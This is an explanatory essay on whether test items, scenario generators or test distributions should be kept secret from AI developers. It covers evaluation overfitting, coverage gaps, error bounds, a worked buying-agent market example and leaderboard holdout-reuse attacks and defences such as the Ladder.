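# Whether Test Items, Scenario Generators or Scenario Distributions Must Be Kept Secret

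## The three things a test can hide from a developer

To test an AI system, a tester runs it through a set of cases and scores its behaviour in each. The tester wants the score to predict how the system will behave in use, such as whether a shopping agent will get its owner a fair price or whether a driving system will brake in time. The developer wants a high score, and a developer who knows enough about the test can raise the score without changing how the system behaves in use. Testers therefore hide parts of the test. They can hide the individual cases, the procedure that generates them, or how often each kind of case appears.

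A test can hide its cases from developers, and machine learning has long relied on this. Developers may use a training set however they like, but their models are ranked on a separate test set. The book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. Cases that testers withhold from developers and use only for scoring form a *holdout*. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a testing programme built on holdouts. According to NIST (2026), the institute acts as a neutral third party and runs other people's models on unreleased data, which therefore cannot have entered the models' training. The institute has only a few datasets so far, and its *FAQs* tell readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. A well-guarded holdout protects the score on the guarded data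 but does not establish whether that score carries over to anything else.

A developer can overfit to a test without meaning to cheat. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues studied systems that learn by trial and reward, and modelled a test as an interaction between a designer and an evaluator. They assumed a self-interested designer, who picks whichever agent scores best even if it will do badly elsewhere. They assumed this because a method that withstands a selfish designer also frees honest ones from worrying about their own biases, not because they thought real designers aim to mislead. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes the same overfitting in language models. When many people work to improve on one popular benchmark, the techniques that suit it survive, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

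The tester's aim also needs to be specified. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, distinguishes benchmarking, which compares models and drives progress, from evaluation, which concerns a model's absolute performance on the cases of interest. A test could rank ten agents correctly and still overstate how well all of them perform. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a customer's money needs to know its absolute performance.

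### A market of buying and selling agents

Simulated markets are a convenient example because researchers already build them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source market in which assistant agents shop for customers, service agents act for businesses, and the two sides search, negotiate, order and pay. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a smaller market whose buyers and sellers are all language models. Each seller can message all the others once a round, which gives them a chance to fix prices.

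Suppose a tester builds a simulator of this sort to judge a buying agent before release. For each run the simulator sets three quantities: the size of a demand shock (a sudden rise in how much other buyers want, from 0 to 50 per cent), the share of sellers who collude (0 to 40 per cent) and the message delay (0 to 10 seconds). The agent gets a shopping list and a budget, and its score is the percentage of the possible savings it secures.

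A *test item* is one concrete case with every setting fixed: a shock of 30 per cent, a fifth of the sellers colluding, a delay of four seconds, and each seller's stock and opening price. The *generator* is whatever produces the items. Here it is a program, but a team of people writing exam questions by hand is also a generator. The program's *seed* is a number that determines which items it produces on a given run, so running it again with the same seed produces the same items.

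Anyone who has the program, its settings and the seed can therefore reproduce the items, and some testers publish everything except the seed. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) does this for agents that solve problems in electric power engineering. The benchmark stores no hidden cases. Its operator takes a public case, redraws the numbers (network parameters, load profiles, the location of a fault) under a private seed, and keeps the draw only if a reference solver can still solve it. Outsiders can see how the hidden cases are made without seeing the cases themselves, which Trashchenkov calls "auditable in mechanism and private in content". The operator also has to withhold the agents' solutions to hidden cases, since these would reveal the answers. The seed must come from a large range. If the market simulator accepted only seeds from 0 to 9,999, a developer with the program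 could produce every possible item and practise on them all.

With a *fresh draw*, the tester produces a new item after the developer has finalised the system, so nobody can have memorised it and even safe storage is unnecessary. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of story puzzles in which the solver must first discover the task, makes this argument: "Nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed." That is right for the items, provided that nobody can predict the seed. But fresh items still come from the same generator in the same proportions, and a developer may know both.

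### Why the generator is not the distribution

The *test distribution*, written G, is how likely each possible item is to appear in the test. A developer can know the generator without knowing G, though people often speak as if the first included the second. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a paper on training vision models, defines a generator as a deterministic function g that turns a list of settings u into an image and its correct label. For the market, u would hold the shock, the share of colluders, the delay and the lesser details, and the item would be x = g(u). The tester draws u from a probability distribution p, which g does not determine, and G is the resulting distribution of items. Changing p while keeping the same g can therefore turn a test made up mostly of calm markets into one made up mostly of cartels.

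Engineers who test automated vehicles already have terms for this. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines a "logical scenario" as one that gives ranges for parameters such as lane width, curve radius and the positions of a car and the truck it follows. A "concrete scenario" picks one value from each range. A logical scenario need not include probabilities or correlations between the parameters, so an engineer can have a complete one without knowing how often anything in it occurs. Correlations also matter in the market. If long delays mostly occur with large shocks, because busy markets are slow, a developer who knows how common each is separately still does not know G.

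So a developer's knowledge can be partial in several ways. One developer can set all the program's parameters but doesn't know the tester's settings, and so can make any item the tester could make but must guess which kinds will be most common in the test. Another can run the program but can't set its parameters. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls generators that accept only a seed "black-box", in contrast to "controllable" ones. Its standard example is Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels, and *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes Procgen's level generation as "both uncontrollable and unobservable". With a black-box market simulator, the developer could not choose to generate a scenario with a cartel. But if the tester also picks seeds at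 random, every run is a draw from G, and the developer can learn what G looks like from enough runs.

A developer can also learn G without a program. Sometimes the tester publishes it. In the double-auction market, opening bids fall uniformly between $80 and $85 and opening asks between $95 and $100, and anyone can reproduce that part of the distribution from this description alone. More often the developer has samples. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation for language models, keeps its live items private but releases its method and ten to twenty illustrative grammar items per language, so that readers can see the form and difficulty of the material. Samples like these also carry information about frequencies. If colluding sellers appear in a tenth of the market items, a developer can estimate that share from 20 released items with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), about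 7 percentage points; with 400 items the error falls to 1.5 points. Rare types are easier to miss, and a type that makes up 1 per cent of G has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing among 20 samples. Whiteson and colleagues relied on this uncertainty when they proposed a test that keeps G secret and gives designers only a fixed set of cases for tuning.

### Two ways to raise a score

The *target distribution*, T, is the set of situations in which the system is meant to work, together with how often each occurs. For the buying agent, these are the real markets to which customers will send it. Testers seldom know T exactly. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of a controller that must keep a helicopter hovering, where the tester has only limited information about typical winds, so G can at best approximate T. The test has a *coverage gap* if the generator rarely or never produces some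 part of T. For example, real sellers might begin to collude halfway through, after a shock, but the market simulator fixes the colluders at the start of each run, so no setting of the three dials will produce that.

An agent thus has three averages: S(items), its score on the items actually used; S(G), its average over everything the test could contain; and S(T), its average over the situations it is meant for. The tester observes S(items) and wants S(T), and the error splits in two:

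S(items) − S(T) = (S(items) − S(G)) + (S(G) − S(T))

NIST's *New Report* names two of these averages. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a benchmark's questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Neither is S(T) unless that universe matches the conditions of use.

*Item-level tuning* raises a score by fitting the particular test items, with no gain on other items from the same distribution. A developer who has seen the test markets can build an agent that goes straight to the cheapest honest seller in each but cannot find that seller in a new market. *Distribution-level tuning* raises the score on all items from G, with no matching gain on T. Suppose that 90 per cent of test markets are calm, meaning that they have no colluding sellers, but only 60 per cent of real markets are. An agent that scores 70 in calm markets and 60 in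 the others averages 69 on the test and 66 in use. The developer then trains it hard on calm markets, which makes it less wary, and it now scores 80 in calm markets and 45 in the others. Its test average rises to 76.5, but its average in use is still 66. Fresh draws from G would keep confirming the 76.5.

A difference between the averages does not prove either kind of tuning. An agent can happen to get items that suit it, and G can be easier than T before anyone has tuned anything. The evidence for tuning is how the difference changes as the developer learns more. Memorising is also not always a fault. In Talwar's example of a transit agency's chatbot, riders will ask what a monthly pass costs, so the test should include that question even if it appears all over the internet, and a bot that answers it correctly from memory is working as it should.

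A developer can tune a model to a test's distribution without intending to and without any test items leaking. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026), which studies language models for Korean dialects, distinguishes contamination, the exposure of test items, from what it calls coupling. In coupling, the evaluation and the pipeline that makes the training data use the same list of dialect features, so a search for leaked items would not detect the problem.

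### What each level of knowledge permits

A developer who has a test's generator can train on far more items than one who has only a fixed set. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators of reasoning problems, each with an automatic checker, and advertises "virtually infinite training data" of adjustable difficulty. The library is used for both training and testing. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* adds that a developer with access to a generator can pick new practice items at every training step based on what the model currently gets wrong. With a fixed set, the developer can choose only among the existing items and eventually has to repeat them.

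| What the developer knows | What the developer can do in the market test | Tuning this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the purpose of the test | Make the agent a better buyer in general | Neither kind, except by accident |
| The items, or the program with its settings and seeds | Memorise the best purchases in each test market | Item-level |
| The program, without the tester's settings | Generate unlimited practice markets, and guess which kinds are common | Distribution-level: neglect whatever the program cannot produce |
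| The distribution, without the program | Specialise in the common kinds of market, and build imitations for practice | Distribution-level: neglect whatever is rare in the test |
| The program and the settings, without the seeds | Generate unlimited practice markets in the test's own proportions | Distribution-level, from both sources |

Many tests with published generators put developers in the bottom row of the table. The 2021 survey describes a common setup in which researchers train on all but a few seeds and test on the rest, and concludes that this checks for little beyond memorising. However, the table lists opportunities, which don't necessarily lead to misleading scores. For example, a developer who practises on a million generated markets may simply end up with a better buyer.

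The remaining questions are which kind of secrecy prevents which kind of tuning, what drawbacks it has, and when a tester can do without it. One drawback is that outside researchers cannot rerun the hidden items of *M-GATE* to check a score. Whiteson and colleagues also point out that a secret G requires a trusted third party, which they thought feasible for a competition but probably not for comparing agents over the years.

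Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that hiding the items cannot stop a certain kind of tuning, whatever agent the developer builds. It cannot show how large the effect will be in practice. Controlled experiments can, because an experimenter can vary what the developer knows, hold the rest constant and measure the difference. However, they usually involve small systems and use a training script in place of a developer who has something to lose. In real tests, such as AI benchmarks, school exams, vehicle emissions checks and bank stress tests, people have money and reputations at stake, and they find tricks that no experimenter thought of. But the effect of secrecy is hard to isolate in these tests, because rules and stakes tend to change along with it and undetected tuning is never recorded.

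## When knowing the generator makes a score misleading

In 2011 Whiteson and colleagues described how a designer's knowledge of a test can make its scores misleading in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with recognising overfitting in the field early. They worried mainly about simulators, which let a designer generate unlimited data, try one variant after another, and become almost certain of the test conditions in advance. A designer with scarce data remains unsure what the next batch will look like, and so has to build something that works under a range of possibilities.

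### Three kinds of overfitting

Whiteson and colleagues use "evaluation overfitting" for any case in which a system does well on the test but not on the target distribution T. In *data overfitting*, a learned function such as a classifier fits one sample so closely that it fails on new data from the same source. This is rarely a problem in reinforcement learning, because the evaluator can run the simulator again for new data.

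In *environment overfitting*, the designer fits the learning program to one environment, meaning one set of rules that determ, for each action, its result and reward. The paper's extreme case is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must get up a steep hill. Researchers have long known the best way to drive the car, so a designer could submit a "learning" program that already contains the solution. It would beat every program that really learns. Testing it in a different environment would expose the problem, whereas testing it on new data from Mountain Car would not.

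A tester can respond by drawing many environments from a distribution G, such as a different wind for each trial of the helicopter controller. The designer no longer knows which wind is coming but may still know how strong the test winds usually are. An agent tuned to winds of that strength can do well in the test but badly in real flights. The paper calls this *uncertainty overfitting*. It amounts to distribution-level tuning, whereas data and environment overfitting are forms of item-level tuning.

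Specialising is not a fault in itself. The paper distinguishes *fitting*, which means customising an agent to T at the expense of everything outside it, from *overfitting*, which means customising it to the test at the expense of T. For example, a buying agent might be excellent at office supplies and hopeless at antiques, and be tested only on office supplies. The agent is fit if its customers buy only office supplies but overfit if they also buy antiques, even though the agent and its score are the same in both cases. Diagnosing overfitting therefore requires some knowledge of T as well as the test results.

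### Open, secret and meta-generalized tests

The paper proposes three ways to run a test with many environments. In the *open* method, designers know G and can tune on as many environments from it as they like. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. An agent fitted to one environment will do poorly, but an agent fitted to G will not.

In the *secret* method, the evaluator hides G, gives designers only a fixed set of tuning environments, and tests their agents on other environments from G. Designers do not know which of many possible distributions produced the tuning set, so they have to build agents that would do well under any of them. Whoever runs the test must hold the hidden material, so designers cannot score their own agents and the method needs a trusted third party. In a comparison over several years, that party would have to keep the secret the whole time.

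The same four researchers had been more sceptical of secrecy two years earlier. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) argued that a tester cannot easily control what designers know about the distribution, because designers learn more about it as they use a benchmark. They therefore recommended choosing a distribution that designers could tune to as much as they liked without harm.

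The *meta-generalized* method is meant to avoid the need for secrecy by having the evaluator define H, a distribution over many possible Gs. For each round of testing, the evaluator draws one G from H and then a series of environments from that G. Designers can sample from H freely, but they don't know which G the evaluator will draw.

| Method | What designers can see | Overfitting it is meant to prevent | What it requires |
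|---|---|---|---|
| Open | G, with unlimited environments | Data, environment | A formal definition of G |
| Secret | A fixed set of environments | Data, environment, uncertainty | A trusted third party, and usually a one-off test |
| Meta-generalized | H, with unlimited Gs and environments | Data, environment, uncertainty | A formal definition of H, and many trials |

The requirements come largely from the slides in which Whiteson and colleagues presented the paper.

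### The experiment of 2011

Whiteson and colleagues tested their approach on three families of environments, built from Mountain Car and two other standard tasks. Each environment scaled, shifted or inverted the agent's observations differently, so the range of values an agent could observe varied greatly between environments. The technique of tile coding divides the range of each observation into tiles and learns a value for each tile. If the tiles have to span too wide a range, they are too coarse to be useful.

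The experiment compared three types of agent. One adjusted its range to what it had observed so far. Another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment. A third, the "cheater", received the correct range for each environment in advance. For each type, the researchers ran 3,024 configurations on the same 25 tuning environments, picked the best, and tested it on 100 new environments. The adaptive agent beat the fixed-range agent in all three families (p < 0.05) and roughly matched the cheater.

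The result supports the claim that varied environments can reward adaptability, but it isn't evidence about secrecy. The researchers designed G themselves and treated it as the target, so there was no separate T on which uncertainty overfitting could have shown up. They also didn't compare designers who knew G with designers who didn't. They called the set-up artificial because they had chosen the distribution to favour the adaptive agent.

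When the researchers pooled the three families, the adaptive configuration with the highest average score did significantly worse than another configuration in head-to-head comparisons. This can happen because reward scales differ between environments, so a few environments with large rewards or penalties can dominate an average. The calculations below avoid this problem by assuming that every item is scored between 0 and 1.

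### Bounds on the two errors

The error in a test score is, as before, the sum of S(items) − S(G) and S(G) − S(T). With fresh draws, only luck can produce the first part, and Hoeffding's inequality limits it. For n independent draws from G and any margin ε,

P(|S(items) − S(G)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). If a score of 1 counts as 100 points, then with 95 per cent confidence an agent's score on 100 items is within 13.6 points of its average on G, and its score on 400 items is within 6.8 points. This holds for every agent, including one whose developer knows G perfectly, but it no longer holds once developers can choose between agents by scoring them repeatedly on the same hidden items.

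More items do nothing for the second part. Its limit is the *total variation distance* between G and T, written TV(G, T), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that G and T give to any set of items. If 30 per cent of real markets are of a type that never appears in the test, the distance is at least 0.30. The bound is

|S(G) − S(T)| ≤ TV(G, T)

To see why, let s(x) be the agent's score on item x. Then S(G) − S(T) is the sum of s(x) × (G(x) − T(x)) over all items. This sum is largest for an agent that scores 1 on every item more common in the test than in use and 0 on every other item, in which case it equals the total variation distance. Swapping G and T gives the limit in the other direction.

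Distribution-level tuning, taken to the extreme, would also produce that worst-case agent. The distance therefore limits how much tuning can exploit the mismatch. This limit depends only on G and T, so secrecy may make a developer less likely to build such an agent, but it does not lower the limit.

The bound assumes that the same item would get the same score in the test and in use. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a looser bound for classifiers that doesn't need this assumption. The error in use is at most the error in the test, plus twice the total variation distance, plus a term for inputs whose correct answer differs between the two. In the market, that last term would matter if real sellers reacted to an offer differently from simulated sellers in the same situation.

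### A higher score for a worse agent

Suppose the market simulator covers 70 per cent of the markets in T, in the right proportions. In the other 30 per cent, honest sellers begin to collude after a shock, a change the simulator cannot produce. An untuned agent scores 0.80 everywhere. A developer who knows the simulator notices that its honest sellers always stay honest, and builds an agent that checks each seller once and then stops comparing prices. This agent strikes deals sooner and scores 0.95 in the covered markets. In the uncovered markets, it keeps buying from the cartel and scores 0.40.

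In the test, the tuned agent wins by 0.95 to 0.80. In use:

Tuned agent: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785

Untuned agent: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.800

The tuned agent scores 15 points higher than the other agent in the test but 1.5 points lower in use. With 400 fresh items, the test lead is larger than the two agents' margins of error combined, so the tester would be confident in the wrong ranking, and more items would increase that confidence.

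The reversal happens because tuning made the agent worse outside the test. If the tuned agent had kept its 0.80 in the uncovered markets, it would average 0.905 in use and rightly rank first, although the test would still overstate its score by 4.5 points. The two agents would tie if it scored 0.45 in those markets. At its actual score there, they would be about level if the simulator covered 73 per cent of T instead of 70. Knowledge of the generator thus produces a wrong ranking only if specialising lowers the agent's score enough in the part that the test leaves out, and arithmetic cannot show how often that happens.

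Researchers often evaluate methods for controlling traffic lights at a few selected intersections, and the results can reverse when more intersections are included. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran six methods at 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City and weighted each intersection by how common its type is. They measured delay relative to a simple fixed-time controller, so a score below 1 means less delay than that controller. One learned method, IPPO, had scored 0.84 at a single intersection. Over all 164 it scored 1.7, the worst of the six. The two methods without learning, one of them a fixed-time controller with some fine-tuning, beat all four learned methods.

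The traffic study does not show that anyone tuned a method to the selected intersection. The reversal could also have occurred because the intersection was unrepresentative, in which case keeping it secret would not have prevented the reversal.

### When a published generator does no harm

If G equals T, the second error is zero for every agent, and publishing the generator is harmless as long as nobody can predict the seeds. Whiteson and colleagues describe an agent that excels on such a test as "fit, not overfit, to G".

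A near match between G and the scenarios met in use is enough to rank two agents correctly if their scores are far apart. One agent may gain from the mismatch while the other loses, so the lead in the test and the lead in use can differ by up to twice the total variation distance between the two distributions. A 15-point lead on G cannot reverse in use if that distance is below 7.5 points. In the market example the distance is 30 points, which is too large to rule out a reversal of such a lead.

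Testers can seldom check the distance directly because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Ben-David and colleagues propose instead collecting examples from both distributions and training a classifier to tell them apart. For the market, the tester would need records of real markets but would not have to know how the agent would have done in them. If the classifier succeeds, G and T differ, but if it fails, they may still differ in ways that this type of classifier cannot detect. Success can also mislead, since the classifier might separate real from simulated markets by something that does not affect the agent, such as the format of the time stamps.

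Robotics researchers can measure the second error more directly, because they can run the same control program in a simulator and on a real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five such programs in three simulators and on real hardware. The average correlation between the simulated and real rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble on the real robots, and the simulator with the lowest correlation included no tests with them. These figures are rough because they rest on five programs and five real trials per condition.

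In the same study, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after some light training on data from the best of the three simulators, so practising on the generator doesn't always spoil a test. A program may do badly just because the simulator is unfamiliar, and a little practice removes that handicap. With too much training, according to the study, a program may learn fixed movements, which makes its simulated score a worse measure of how it copes with change.

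In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation correctly ranked two robot programs in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the first program succeeded in 40 per cent of real attempts and 37.5 per cent of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35 per cent of real attempts and 73.75 per cent of simulated ones. The wrong ranking would have mattered little because the real difference is small. The absolute score is the larger problem, because the second program's simulated success rate was more than double its real one.

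A tester with access to some real cases can correct for such errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, draw cases from the target distribution, recreate all of them in a simulator, and run a small random subset on a real robot as well. Their estimate is

S(T) ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the cases run both ways

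The second average estimates the simulator's bias and removes it. For equally tight bounds on real performance, the method needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials than real testing alone. It brought no benefit in a case where the simulator was too far from reality. The simulator does not have to be secret, but each agent needs new real trials because the simulator's bias will be larger for an agent tuned to it.

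A tester needs far fewer real trials to detect an inflated score than to detect a wrong ranking. By Hoeffding's formula, 200 real purchases give a margin of 9.6 points, which is enough to show that a test score of 0.95 is inflated when it should be 0.785. The tester would need more than 30,000 purchases for each agent to establish that the untuned agent is better by 1.5 points.

### What changes when the tester hides G

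Now suppose the tester keeps both the market simulator and G secret. The developer never learns that simulated sellers stay honest, so they have no reason to drop the price checks, and they submit the agent that scores 0.80 both in the test and in use. Customers get the better agent because secrecy prevented the tuning.

But another developer who also knows nothing about the simulator might build an agent with the same weakness by accident, because nobody on the team considered that an honest seller could join a cartel. That agent scores 0.95 in the secret test and 0.785 in use, just as it would if G were public, because an agent's average on G doesn't depend on who has seen G. Hiding G prevents developers from tailoring an agent to it, but it does not reveal failures in the coverage gap. It may even make the gap last longer, because outside experts cannot examine a hidden generator and point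 out what is missing.

The tuning environments that designers receive under the secret method have the same gap. If G matched T, the chance that none of 20 sample markets contained a seller who changed sides would be 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand. A designer who finds none can safely conclude that such sellers are rare in the test, and tune accordingly. If the missing type made up only 5 per cent of markets, its absence would be much harder to infer, since 20 samples would miss it 36 per cent of the time even if the test included it. Small gaps are therefore harder to detect than large ones under the secret method, although large gaps do more damage.

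The secret method does have one advantage for coverage. Whiteson and colleagues note that an evaluator who uses it never has to define G formally and only needs a supply of sample environments. A tester could therefore build items from records of real purchases, which would include sellers who changed sides even if the tester had never thought of such sellers. These items would close the gap because they come from T, and they would close it equally well if the tester announced the procedure and withheld only the records. However, records don't show how a seller would have answered an offer that nobody made.

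### Widening the test in the open

The tester can also leave everything public and make G broader. Whiteson and colleagues recommended this in 2009 for when agents approach the best possible score. If 30 per cent of the market tester's items include sellers who change sides, then G equals T and the tuned agent scores 0.785 in the test too. The tester has to know about the gap to close it this way.

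A tester who doesn't know which markets the simulator is missing might include every kind imaginable. Suppose half the items come from the 70 per cent that the simulator already covered, a quarter from the missing 30 per cent, and a quarter from exotic markets that never occur in practice. The test now covers all of T, but the total variation distance has only fallen from 0.30 to 0.25, because the proportions are wrong. If the tuned agent scores 0.40 in the exotic markets and the untuned one 0.80, their overall scores are 0.675 and 0.80. That ranking is correct, but the gap is 12.5 points when the real one is 1.5, and the test rewards developers for skill in markets that don't exist.

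Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise caution about new or modified environments. Few environments have lasted, and researchers refined those few over years or decades. A new one may be faulty, researchers have to retune older methods to it for a fair comparison, and earlier scores no longer apply. Losing those scores is awkward for an open test, since its main attraction is that researchers can compare agents over the years. Patterson and colleagues also warn that people who adjust an environment and an algorithm together can unknowingly favour their own algorithm.

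Testing more broadly need not require more trials. Patterson and colleagues suggest pooling several environments and doing fewer runs in each, which takes little extra computing. By Hoeffding's inequality, 400 independent items give a margin of 6.8 points however broad G is. Breadth takes more computing when each item needs its own training run. Jayawardana and colleagues, who evaluated methods that train a separate model for each intersection, estimate that a real task can easily have hundreds or thousands of variants. They found it hard to estimate a method's overall performance from a subset because the learned methods' performance varied so much between variants.

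Randomising over many Gs can require far more items. Items from the same G are related, so 20 distributions with 20 items each do not count as 400 independent items. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to only 20 independent averages and guarantees a margin no tighter than 30 points. To get back to 6.8 points, the tester would need 400 distributions, or 8,000 items in all. This is the worst case, and the true error will be smaller if the agent does about equally well under every distribution.

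Only tests of agents that learn from one item to the next need these long series. A buying agent that keeps notes between shopping trips could work out during a series what kind of market it is in, so a test of that ability has to keep drawing items from the same G for a while. An agent that starts every item afresh cannot use such information, so the tester can draw one item from each of 400 distributions, which is equivalent to drawing 400 items from a single broad one.

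Whiteson and colleagues argue that the meta-generalized method protects against uncertainty overfitting without secrecy, because H can represent the evaluator's own uncertainty about T. But it protects only against what the evaluator is uncertain about. A market tester could vary the size of the shocks, the share of colluders and the message delays across 400 distributions. If the colluders are set at the start of a run and never change in any of these distributions, an agent that checks each seller only once will still score well. Because H is public, the agent's developer can confirm this before submitting it.

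## How secrets are lost through scores, samples and leaks

Hoeffding's inequality limits how much luck can affect a score only if the developer chose the agent without learning anything about the test items. Every score the tester reports reveals something about the items, even if nobody outside sees them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied analysts who work *adaptively*, meaning they use earlier results to decide what to try next. One score reveals very little, but a developer can combine information from many scores.

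### Working out the answers from the scores

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the tester tossed a coin to decide each correct answer. Nobody can expect to score more than 50 per cent on new questions of this kind. A developer fills in 100 answer sheets at random, submits them and gets a score for each.

1. The sheets score close to 50 per cent but seldom exactly 50. The standard deviation is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 points, and the average distance from 50 is 1.3 points.
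2. The developer flips every answer on each sheet that scored below 50, so a sheet with 48.7 per cent becomes one with 51.3. The 100 sheets now average 51.3 per cent.
3. For each question, the developer takes the majority answer across the sheets. On average 51.3 of the 100 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 5 votes, so the majority is right about 60 per cent of the time.
4. The developer submits the majority answers and scores about 60 per cent.

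On fresh questions, the same method still scores 50 per cent. The developer gained the extra 10 points without needing to read the test questions. That gain is more than six standard deviations, so a tester who trusted the usual margin of error would mistake it for real skill.

For k submissions and n items, the final score is roughly 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n), as long as k is well below n. Once the low-scoring sheets are flipped, each sheet beats chance by an amount of order 1/√n, and a majority vote among k sheets multiplies that advantage by about √k. With 400 submissions the score would reach about 69 per cent. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proves that the inflation is at least of order √(k/n) for a version of the attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them.

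Dwork and colleagues showed that an ordinary routine can inflate a score by accident, much as filling in answer sheets at random can do deliberately. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label, all of it random noise. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. The analyst's only mistake was to use the same holdout to select the attributes and then to score the classifier.

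### Reporting less

Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt showed that it works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. For 1,000 items that is 3.2 percentage points, so reporting whole percentages would not stop it. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time, which would have been too coarse for the attack only if a test had more than 10 billion items.

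Under Blum and Hardt's own defence, the *Ladder*, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The worst-case error is of order (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within what the luckiest of the random submissions would have achieved anyway. In the example with 1,000 questions and 100 sheets, that error would be about 4 points instead of 10. However, a developer who makes a small but real improvement doesn't find out.

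The Ladder works because it leaves the developer with few possible histories. If a developer can have seen only N different sequences of feedback, they can have ended up with at most N different agents, and Hoeffding's inequality can cover all of them at once with a margin of

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. N appears only inside a logarithm, so it can be enormous. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used a stricter Ladder that reports a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million histories can lead to the seventh improvement. The margin there is 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first submission.

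Dwork and colleagues proposed a different filter, *Thresholdout*, for developers who also have training data. It compares a model's averages on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If not, the developer gets the holdout average plus random noise, and the tester deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50 per cent. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

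According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items that the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Reporting several scores per submission also weakens the Ladder. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) considered leaderboards that score submissions on several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, and let users weight them. Many more submissions can then be best under some user's weighting, and each new best releases information. In the worst case, having on the order of log k criteria is enough to raise the required number of items to order √k.

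Allouah and Duchi tested this on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard published only an overall score, and only when it set a new record, the combined rule came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 48.5 per cent of trials. This rose to 95.2 per cent when the leaderboard published task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had clearly beaten. So a market tester who reports savings, speed and complaints separately helps customers more but uses up the hidden items faster.

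A simpler option for a tester with a generator is to draw new items for every submission. The answer sheets from the example would then be worthless, because each score would refer to different questions. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) points out that the data this requires grows in proportion to the number of adaptive queries, whereas adding noise to the answers reduces the requirement to roughly the square root of that number. A hundred submissions of 1,000 questions need 100,000 questions, which is far more than a team of exam writers could produce but may take a simulator only some computing time. For testers in between, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round of a competition, turning the old one into a validation set, which developers may tune on.

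Fresh draws protect only the items, though. A developer who gets enough scores can still tune to G without ever seeing an item.

### Little overfitting in real contests

Although the attacks show that developers could exploit scores, there is surprisingly little evidence that they do. Blum and Hardt mentioned many Kaggle forum posts about "overfitting to the holdout", but when they re-ran 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest through the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

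*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, on which scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. If competitors had fitted their models to the public part, they should have scored higher on it than on the private part. The study found little or no sign of this. Even among the top submissions, the possible effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy, and most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or a split that wasn't random.

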